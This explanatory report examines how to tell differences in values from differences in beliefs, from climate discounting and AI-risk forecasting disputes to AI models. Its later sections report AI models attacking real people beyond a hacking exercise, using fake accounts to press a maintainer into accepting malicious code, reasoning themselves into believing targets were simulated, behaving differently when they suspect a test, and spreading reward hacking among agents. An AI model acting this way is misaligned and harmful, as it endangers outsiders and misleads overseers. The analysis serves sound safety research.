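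Even then, the test needs someone whose beliefs and values we can swap. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley imagine that the British parliament votes to support a bombing campaign and the French parliament votes to oppose it. In each parliament, half the members think their side is right, and the other half have no opinion and are worried about the next election. Britain and France disagree, but neither parliament has a shared belief about whether the bombing is right. If the flood wall goes to a vote of the whole council, we may have to repeat the test for every councillor.

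## What studies of human disagreements have found

The swap test requires separate statements of each side's beliefs and values, which people in real disputes rarely give. Economists who study climate policy come closer than most, because they put both into one formula for deciding how much a government should spend today to prevent harm in the distant future.

### Two economists and one formula

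Governments usually count a future cost as smaller than the same cost today, and the discount rate is the percentage by which they shrink it for each year of delay. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, explain the standard way to choose this rate, called the simple Ramsey rule:

$$r=\delta+\eta g$$

- r is the discount rate.
- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, or how much less a person's wellbeing counts for each year we have to wait for it. If δ is zero, everyone counts equally whenever they live.
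- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, after inflation.
- η (eta) sets how quickly an extra pound loses its worth as people get richer. If η is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

The term g is a forecast, while δ and η look like values. The product ηg is included because people in the future will probably be richer than we are, so a pound of damage will hurt them less.

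The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus reached very different conclusions about how much to spend on slowing climate change. Stern used a discount rate of 1.4 percent in a 2007 review for the British government, and Nordhaus used a long-term rate of 4.5 percent in 2008. Growth varies over time in Nordhaus's model, so the growth rate below is the one that produces his 4.5 percent rate.

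| | δ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 1.5% | 4.5% |

Suppose climate change will do £1 million of damage in 100 years. Stern discounts future damage at 1.4% a year, so he would pay up to £249,000 today to prevent it (£1 million divided by 1.014 a hundred times). Nordhaus discounts it at 4.5% a year, so he would pay up to about £12,000. We can then put some of Nordhaus's numbers into Stern's calculation and see how the result changes.

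| What Stern takes from Nordhaus | Discount rate | Most he would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4% | £249,000 |
| g | 1.6% | £204,000 |
| η | 2.7% | £70,000 |
| δ | 2.8% | £63,000 |
| δ and η | 4.1% | £18,000 |
| All three | 4.5% | £12,000 |

Stern would pay £100,000 to prevent the damage, but Nordhaus wouldn't. Stern would change his mind if he adopted either of Nordhaus's value terms, δ or η, but not if he adopted only his growth forecast. The two value terms account for 2.7 of the 3.1 percentage points between their discount rates if we change them before the growth forecast, and 2.9 if we change them after it.

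Despite this apparent value gap, the symbols don't neatly separate values from beliefs, because Stern's δ reflects a belief about extinction. He thought every generation should count equally, and he set δ above zero only because humanity might die out. An extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to nearly 10 percent over a century.

Nordhaus took what Drupp and colleagues describe as a descriptive approach, in which the discount rate should match the returns that people actually get on their investments. He didn't argue that people born later matter less. On this view, if an ordinary investment would leave our descendants richer than a climate project would, we should make the ordinary investment. Nordhaus chose his δ and η to fit market returns and would presumably change them if returns changed, so in that respect they are more like estimates than terminal values. But the decision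 to follow the market, rather than ask what we owe to future people, is at least partly a value judgement. Nordhaus accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire" by deciding on everyone's behalf what we owe to future people.

### What the other experts think

Stern and Nordhaus are only two people, and they agree closely about growth. Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 economists who had published on discounting, and 185 gave numerical answers. They asked the economists for each term of the formula separately. They then asked what discount rate the economists would recommend for public projects lasting more than a century, which the economists could choose without using the formula.

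| | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.5 | 0 to 8% |
| η | 1 | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0 to 5 |
| g | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.9 | −2 to 5% |
| Recommended rate | 2% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 0 to 10% |

Raising one term by one standard deviation, with the others at their averages, raises the formula's result by about 1.5 points for δ, 1.4 for η and 1.2 for g. So among experts in general, differences in growth forecasts matter nearly as much as differences in either value term, which is not apparent from comparing Stern and Nordhaus alone.

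However, the formula is a poor guide to the experts' recommendations. Their own numbers imply an average rate of 3.5 percent, over a percentage point higher than the average they recommended, and the two rates matched for only 36 experts. If everyone followed the formula, an expert whose δ was one point higher would recommend a rate one point higher. The actual difference was about a third of a point, and η on its own had no significant effect on the recommended rate.

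The experts' views on the purpose of a discount rate mattered more. Drupp and colleagues asked them how much weight governments should give to justice towards future generations and how much to returns on financial assets. The results imply that someone who gave all the weight to returns would recommend a rate 2 percentage points higher than someone who gave it all to justice. Most experts gave some weight to both.

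The recommended rates also varied with considerations that the formula omits. Experts whose comments mentioned uncertainty recommended rates 0.7 points lower than the others, and those who mentioned the growing scarcity of environmental goods recommended rates one point lower. If clean rivers become rare while other goods become plentiful, people may value the rivers more even as they get richer. These considerations are mostly beliefs about how the world works, and a survey limited to δ, η and g would not have recorded them.

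Drupp and colleagues emphasise how much the experts agree. Seventy-seven percent would accept a rate of 2 percent, and 92 percent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent. But preventing our £1 million of damage is worth £370,000 at 1 percent and £52,000 at 3 percent, so experts can still disagree substantially within that range.

Agreement on a rate can also hide differences in both values and beliefs. Suppose one economist has a δ of 0 and expects growth of 2 percent, while another has a δ of 1 percent and expects growth of 1 percent. If η is 1 for both, each recommends a rate of 2 percent. If both then come to believe that the economy will stop growing, the first will recommend 0 percent and the second 1 percent, so they will disagree about the rate even though their forecasts now match.

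Less is known about what the public thinks. Surveys of ordinary people don't usually measure the parameters of the Ramsey rule, which is partly why *Discounting disentangled* remains useful. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) takes these parameters from it because a much larger survey, of about 80,000 laypeople, provides only general indices of their attitudes to time and risk.

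### The same rate for different reasons

Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put similar questions to moral philosophers who had worked on discounting. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, 91 percent of the philosophers were comfortable with a rate of 2 percent, compared with 77 percent of the economists. We might have expected the two groups to disagree more if the dispute is partly about ethics. When the researchers applied the recommended rate in an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's climate model, the best policy was to keep warming below two degrees, in line with the United Nations target.

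The 91 percent comes from a very small group. The researchers found only 46 suitable philosophers in the world, of whom 29 replied, and almost half of those didn't say what the rate should be. Some may have left the question blank because they object to reducing the interests of future people to a percentage, in which case the figure leaves out the philosophers who disagree most.

The written comments show less agreement than the numbers. One philosopher wrote that we have a duty not to harm future generations, and suggested a very low rate. Another thought it permissible, and sometimes required, to give more weight to people who are "nearer and dearer to us". Nesje and colleagues conclude that the apparent agreement hides important differences over ethics. Similarly, the two doctors wrote the same prescription for different reasons.

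### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

A discount rate reflects both values and forecasts, so a plain probability should be easier to interpret. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed greatly about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100.

Eleven of the participants were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) and two were experts in the field. The other eleven were experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Neither group was meant to represent experts in general.

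The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, writing forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

| Median estimate of the risk by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group changed its views a little, but many participants said the arguments they had heard were not the reason. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

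The institute also asked the participants to look for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5 percent of the gap. For the median pair of opponents, the gap would shrink from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

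This is less damning than it sounds, because two people who could settle most of a disagreement with one question would probably have done so already. The two groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were about whether research on controlling AI would succeed, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and whether AI systems would try to gain power. Answering one group's questions often wouldn't persuade the other. Some popular topics, such as the effect of AI on the economy over the next few years, would do little to persuade either group.

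The groups agreed about some surprising things. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. But they disagreed about how fast things would happen. The sceptics' median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

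The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one, such as our own, arrives. Aumann's theorem requires people to start with the same credences, so it gives no reason to expect these groups to converge, however long they talk.

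The study is good evidence that a difference in belief can persist through weeks of careful discussion. It is much weaker evidence that the two groups had the same values, because it measured only their probability estimates. The concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics', so a sceptic would have to consider the catastrophe more than 160 times as bad as the concerned group does to be equally worried. A difference in values could be even larger than that, since someone who counts everyone who might ever live could easily rate extinction thousands of times worse than someone who counts only people alive today. The institute also acknowledges that its definition of an AI takeover may not fit people's ideas of which futures are good or bad, which would allow their values to influence their forecasts.

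*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Most of its cruxes won't be settled until 2030, but the institute's earlier, larger forecasting tournament has had an early check. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to AI benchmark progress that then happened. The field guide says domain experts underestimated progress too. This counts somewhat against the sceptics' view that change is slow, but predicting test scores two years ahead is very different from predicting extinction by 2100.

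### Sorting the arguments on a podcast

Few people will spend eighty hours in a structured argument, but many will spend three hours on a podcast. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI between 2018 and 2026. The method has four main steps:

1. Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately list each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. They include premises that the guest left unstated but that the argument needs. A third model, GPT-4.1, compares the lists and makes the final decision.
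2. The models label each premise as a current or past fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or an evaluation.
3. They pair each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic, and ask whether one person could hold both. If so, the pair doesn't count as a disagreement.
4. For the remaining pairs, they look for premises that conflict. A conflict is a root if settling the others wouldn't make it disappear.

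The researchers applied this to arguments about whether AI could wipe out humanity, how it will affect jobs, and how it will affect human relationships. The table shows where the root conflicts were and, in brackets, each type's share of all premises. Most of the remaining conflicts were about definitions.

| Type of premise | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current or past facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
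| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Causes | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Evaluations | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

The 33 percent figure covers all conflicts, not only root conflicts. This report counts disagreements about facts, forecasts and causes as differences in belief. Such differences make up about 85 percent of the root conflicts over extinction and 93 percent of those over jobs, but closer to 60 percent of those over relationships.

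Two pairs of people illustrate these categories. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree about how AI will develop and whether we could recover from a failure. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually enough for people to add safeguards, and that good AI systems can stop bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks AI systems will keep changing themselves, and that humanity won't get a second chance if one escapes control. In the second pair, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, cites evidence that talking to a chatbot can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't deny this evidence, but he thinks contact with real people is better, and further measurements of loneliness wouldn't settle whether he is right.

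Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio differ in both their beliefs and their values. They agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labour market will correct itself, which are questions about causes. They also disagree about how desirable the change is on balance, and whether the people it hurts should get urgent help even if it is good on average.

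Many opponents didn't contradict each other. When the models paired optimists with pessimists, the two views couldn't both be right in 82 percent of the pairs on extinction, but in only 37 percent of those on jobs and 26 percent of those on relationships. For example, someone who says that chatbots comfort the lonely and someone who worries that they manipulate the young could both be right.

The percentages have several limitations, the biggest being that they count every conflict equally, however much it contributes to the disagreement. Two people might disagree about nine causal claims and one value, and the value might be the only reason they reach different conclusions. To find out, we would have to run the swap test on each pair, but the transcripts rarely contain the numbers needed.

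People can also agree on a value as stated and still weigh it differently. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they might disagree about whether to accept the same small risk of it in exchange for the same cures and comforts. Value gaps between near-aligned agents are usually differences in weight, so a search for contradictory premises will tend to miss them.

Koçak and colleagues consider the related objection that speakers leave their values unstated. The models did have to supply 43 percent of the evaluative premises, compared with 9 percent of the factual ones. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers these hidden premises, and that the Forecasting Research Institute's participants, who had months to bring up their values, also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The first reply depends on the models guessing correctly. The second is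 weaker than it looks, because the institute had asked its participants to explain a difference in probabilities, which they were unlikely to explain mainly with values.

The models labelled conflicts fairly consistently. When both found the same conflict, they gave it the same label 83 to 87 percent of the time, though they both found any given conflict only about 70 to 74 percent of the time. Two doctoral students checked whether the models had summarised each guest's reasoning properly, and accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. They did not check whether the conflicts were labelled correctly. They had also reviewed an earlier version using the same 30 guests' summaries, so the result may overstate how well the method would handle new material.

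The higher share of value conflicts in the debate about relationships could also be due to chance. That debate included only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the margin of error on the difference runs from about 5 points below the expected share to 21 above it. The difference between the three debates is plausible, but a larger sample of arguments about AI companions might shrink it.

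### What happens when people learn the facts

An experimenter can also change a person's belief and see whether their politics change with it. In *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution* (2018), Alberto Alesina, Stefanie Stantcheva and Edoardo Teso asked people in France, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States how likely a child from a poor family was to become rich. They then showed some respondents information suggesting that poor children's chances were low. Both left- and right-wing respondents became more pessimistic, but only those on the left became more supportive of redistribution.

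The result could mean that people on the right care less about poor children, but many of them also distrusted the government, which could explain it equally well. If you think public programmes don't help the poor, or make things worse, then learning that the poor are in more trouble than you thought gives you no reason to want more programmes. The experiment changed people's beliefs about how much trouble the poor are in, but didn't change their beliefs about whether programmes help.

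Oscar Barrera, Sergei Guriev, Emeric Henry and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied votes more directly in *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics* (2020). During the 2017 French presidential campaign, they showed some voters misleading claims about refugees by the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, some the official figures, and some both. The claims increased support for her. The official figures corrected what people believed but didn't undo the increase. The researchers' main explanation is that even a correction makes voters think about immigration, which was Le Pen's strongest subject.

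A change in belief may also be too small to change a choice. Suppose Anna, the councillor, would pay up to 20 for the flood wall, and a report lowers that limit to 15. If the wall costs 10, she will still vote for it, and a researcher who recorded only her vote would conclude that the facts made no difference to her.

If someone accepts a correction and keeps the same view, we learn that the view didn't depend on the corrected belief alone, but not whether it depended on a value. In a better experiment, researchers would correct several connected beliefs at once and ask how much people want a policy, not only whether they want it. They would also ask people beforehand what would change their minds, instead of deciding for them what their view depends on.

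Researchers who disagreed about whether people on one side of politics resist evidence more jointly designed two studies of 6,181 Americans (Bowes 2025, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*). They found that political ideology had only very small effects on how far people changed their beliefs in response to evidence. This fits the experiment on poor children's chances, where both sides accepted the bad news but differed over what to do about it.

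### How opponents explain each other

When people meet someone who disagrees with them, most have to guess why. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo studied how people make such judgements. They asked 238 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure they were that certain statements about science, politics, religion or morality were true. Each participant then saw how sure various other people were and rated how much they disagreed with each of them.

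The gap between the participant's number and the other person's, and how extreme the participant's own belief was, both helped predict whether the participant would consider the other person biased, cold or incompetent. Participants knew nothing about that person except a single number on a scale. One limitation is that the study asked about warmth and competence indirectly, through how people who shared the participant's view would see the other person.

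In *Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict* (2014), Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges asked American Democrats and Republicans, as well as Israelis and Palestinians, why each side took part in their conflict. People tended to say that their own side acted more out of love for its members than hatred for its opponents, and that the reverse was true of the other side.

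These answers can't all be right. If Democrats are mostly motivated by love, as they say, then Republicans misjudge them, and the same is true the other way round. Both sides may be flattering themselves, and their opponents may see them more clearly, since people aren't always honest with themselves about hatred. But when Waytz and colleagues offered Democrats and Republicans money for accurate answers about the other party, participants attributed more love and less hatred to its members. At least some of them seem to have been able to judge their opponents more fairly all along, but needed a reason to do so.

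## Value gaps and belief gaps in AI models

Researchers can put an AI model through the same argument twice with one fact changed, which they can't do with a person, because the person remembers the first time. Apart from what it learned in training, a language model's only information about its current task is the text it is given. Researchers can save that text at any point, change one sentence, and run the model from there as often as they like. They can also ask one copy a question while another continues the task without receiving it, so the question can't affect the second copy. If Anna asks Ben how likely a flood is, by contrast, her question may change how he votes on the wall.

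Here, "values" and "beliefs" describe patterns in a model's behaviour, because a trained model doesn't store them in separate places where researchers could read them. A model treats a claim as true if it acts on it, for example by no longer looking for a file after reading that someone deleted it. It values something to the extent that it keeps working towards it when the facts and the available means change. A model can be inconsistent, treating a claim as true when it answers questions but ignoring it when it acts. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, so interpreting even a complete set of replays requires some assumptions about how the model turns wants into actions.

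### A real person in a simulated exercise

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's software project, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

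Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". This suggests a belief gap. Perhaps it took them for characters in the exercise and would have left them alone if it had believed they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested that explanation by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

During a long task, a model periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then made up to 16 corrections. In some, they stated that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that an attack would have consequences for real people. In others, they removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation.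 The model then continued the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the responses so that nothing reached the real internet. Separate copies of the model answered questions about the same situation.

With about four or more corrections, the copies that answered questions usually said that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but the copies doing the task attacked as often as before. With all 16 corrections, they continued in all 25 replays, where preparing an attack counted as continuing it. A true rate of 89 percent would produce that result about one time in twenty, but a model that was merely misinformed should have stopped far more than 11 percent of the time.

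A formula like the one for the flood wall shows what the unchanged rate could mean. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 10 to an agent, the attack is sure to succeed, and harming a real stranger costs the agent h. If its credence that the stranger is real is q, it attacks when

$$10 > q\,h$$

If h is 50, the agent attacks only while q is below 0.2, so convincing corrections would stop it. If h is 5, it attacks even when it is certain. So either Mythos 5 gave the harm little weight while it was working, or the corrections didn't raise the credence it acted on.

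The researchers then added a section to the summary that ordered Mythos 5 not to attack, and the number of replays with an attack fell from 25 to 3. So the model could read the summary and act on it. It had already been told that the maintainer was real and out of scope, so it seems to have given the order more weight than harm to a stranger. But the order might also have changed its belief about what the people running the exercise would accept, and that might have been enough to cause the drop. The summary also still listed the attack among the next steps, which might have led the model to overlook the information about the maintainer in some replays, though probably not in all 25.

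### Which beliefs could still explain the attack

The replays are strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked because nobody had told it the maintainer was real. They are also evidence against the idea that it couldn't work out that the attack was harmful, since copies of it worked this out when asked. Three other explanations remain possible.

The copies doing the task may not have thought about harm. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 percent of the attacking runs contained written reasoning about harm to real people. A hacking task directs the model's attention away from the harm that a direct question would bring up. A doctor might similarly remember a patient's allergy when asked about it but forget it while writing the prescription. If she forgot only facts that got in her way, though, we would start to doubt that she was really forgetting them.

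Alternatively, Mythos 5 may have argued itself into a false belief. In the 25 replays with every correction in place, the researchers asked the model after each turn whether the maintainer was real. The longer an attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, though it hadn't found better evidence for this. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed and judged that the evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, supported a link in one, and did neither in six.

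Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use one. In 34 percent, it argued that the exercise had to have a reliable solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone should sometimes produce mistakes in the other direction. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer of these mistakes, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

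The researchers call this motivated reasoning. If they are right, this is a belief gap that a value helped produce. The same would be true of the wife if her hopes had made her more confident that her husband would recover.

Finally, Mythos 5 may have suspected that everything was simulated, including the corrections, as was true in the replays. But it wrote in only 9 percent of runs that its tool results might be simulated. It attacked in every run, so this suspicion can explain the attacks only if the model usually left it out of its written reasoning. Models do leave things out, so the low rate weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

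The gap between answers and actions also depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison often answered yes and attacked anyway. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". By then, the company had already revised its explanation of some similar cases. In July it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during exercises that were meant to be offline, and had said the models seemed to think their targets were simulated. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic said it should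 not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and it now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

One of the three incidents also involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the run, without the rest of the record. The copies were much more likely than Mythos 5 had been during the run to see signs of a real system. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points in the original run, it had noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, which is a good reason to stop investigating only if the agent doesn't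 care whether the environment is real.

Mythos 5's answers to questions weren't entirely reliable either. It was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Researchers can keep a question from affecting the task by asking a separate copy of the model, but the copy may still adjust its answer to its audience, as Ben might when the council asks him about floods.

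In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. The model assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. So a false belief about permission seems to explain much of what the model did, though it was reckless not to check. Someone who saw only the two attacks could have concluded that both models had the same fault. The comparison isn't exact, because one experiment changed the evidence about permission and the other changed the evidence about whether the situation was real.

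The third incident shows how little we can learn from a single run. An internal research model attacked outside systems, realised that they were real, and stopped, seemingly out of concern for the victims. But when researchers reran the model from points in the same record, it continued the attack in most cases.

### When a model suspects a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could go beyond its task and attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning for not going through with the attack when it held back.

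| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

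Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. If the attack became easier, we should expect GPT-5.5's score to rise first.

Two kinds of suspicion bias these figures in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects nobody to be hurt. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack a real person. Its attacks still went beyond its instructions. Models also sometimes mistake real surroundings for fake ones. OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76 percent of its staff's everyday use of a model.

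A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Anthropic models considered it much more often, and they attacked far less. Their values may have improved, or they may have become better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. Anthropic has some evidence for improvement, since adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI says it can't confidently attribute the change to better alignment.

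Researchers can also check a model's internal activity for suspicion that it is being tested, without relying on what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one such measurement. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32 percent of those of Opus 5, internal readings suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's choices changed, or by how much. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model's behavior with and without the suspicion.

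### Copies that behave differently

Two copies of one model have had identical training, so any difference in their behavior must come from chance or their surroundings. Sumer Vaid (2026) relied on this reasoning in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments on six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

The experiments compared agents working alone with agents that could see a teammate cheat. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it, and they kept cheating in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

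Beliefs explain the difference between an honest team and a cheating team more naturally than values do, although an observer would probably say the teams had different values. An agent that sees a cheat accepted learns that cheating works and that nobody minds. But if that were the whole explanation, seeing a cheat rejected should have discouraged the other agents, and it did little to prevent cheating. Perhaps the agents imitate whatever their teammates do, or the example simply shows them a shortcut they hadn't noticed. They may also have been almost indifferent between cheating and honest work, like the models near a tie that Xu describes, so that almost anything could change their choice.

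The honest agents and the ones that cheated started with the same dispositions, including one to copy a teammate. Different behavior is evidence of different values only if the agents were in matching situations. Teammates are part of the situation, as they were when Paliskara and colleagues compared shared and separate agents.

### Different models with the same questions

One way to match the situations is to give every model the same questions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. A model spec is a developer's document setting out how its models should behave. The researchers generated more than 300,000 questions that forced a choice between two reasonable values, such as fairness to poorer customers and business success. They gave the questions to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google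 and xAI, and scored how far each answer favoured either value. The models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 questions.

Some of this divergence depended on the developer. For example, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models leaned towards efficiency. But models that were supposed to follow the same document diverged too. Where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another, frequent violations of the company's specification were five to thirteen times as common as elsewhere. The researchers traced many of these cases to principles in the specification that conflicted or could be read in several ways. AI judges also often disagreed about whether an answer complied.

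Models that behave differently under pressure may differ in their values or only in their beliefs. Suppose a specification requires models to assume that users mean well and also to avoid helping anyone cause harm. One model answers a question about poisons and another refuses. They may weigh the two principles differently, or one may believe the user is probably a novelist and the other that the user is probably a poisoner. Researchers could check by adding a sentence to the question that establishes who is asking. If the models then agreed, their original disagreement was due to a difference in belief.

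### Fitting a utility function to a model

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to measure AI models' values directly. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, for many pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders. They then looked for the utility function that best predicted the model's answers, allowing for some randomness. Utility functions fitted the larger models better. Those models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the value they placed on a lottery was closer to the average value of its prizes, weighted by probability, as the expected utility formula requires.

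Utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although a model would normally say that all lives are equal if asked directly.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged this kind of inference in *Randomness, Not Representation*, finding that small changes in a question's presentation can greatly change the preferences models express. A forced choice also hides indifference, since a model with no preference between two options must still pick one. If a trivial feature of the wording then tips the answer the same way each time, the fitted utilities will show a preference the model doesn't have. The criticism is stronger against particular exchange rates than against the finding that larger models answer more consistently, since random answers wouldn't produce that pattern.

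The exchange rates may also reflect beliefs. A model might expect a rescue in one country to do more good because it associates that country with longer lives or better hospitals. Lotteries with stated odds avoid part of this problem because the researchers supply the probabilities. This works only if the model accepts those probabilities, and Mythos 5 could repeat a correction without acting on it.

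### Consistent and erratic error

Some mistakes come from neither a value nor a belief. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a model's error is the same every time and how much varies from run to run. For numerical answers, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 50. A model that always answers 60 has an average squared error of 100, and so does a model that answers 40 half the time and 60 the other half. The first has an incoherence of 0 and the second an incoherence of 1.

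Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose in every task and leading model they studied as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. Model size had mixed effects, and larger models were more incoherent in several settings. In one experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a goal. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

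An erratic agent can appear to want something different each time, which can mislead anyone who infers its values from a few long runs. But measuring incoherence can't separate values from beliefs, because an agent that wants the wrong thing and one with a fixed false belief will both repeat the same mistake and have low incoherence. Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 replays, a consistency that chance can't explain. The internal research model was at least partly erratic, since it stopped its attack once but usually continued it in the reruns.

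## Where the model of people as utility maximisers fails

Nadia, Tom, Anna and Ben had utility functions because the examples gave them one. Real people may not have one at all. Someone who claims that people "have utility functions" might mean any of three things:

- Some utility function fits everything a person does.
- A person's preferences are consistent enough to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
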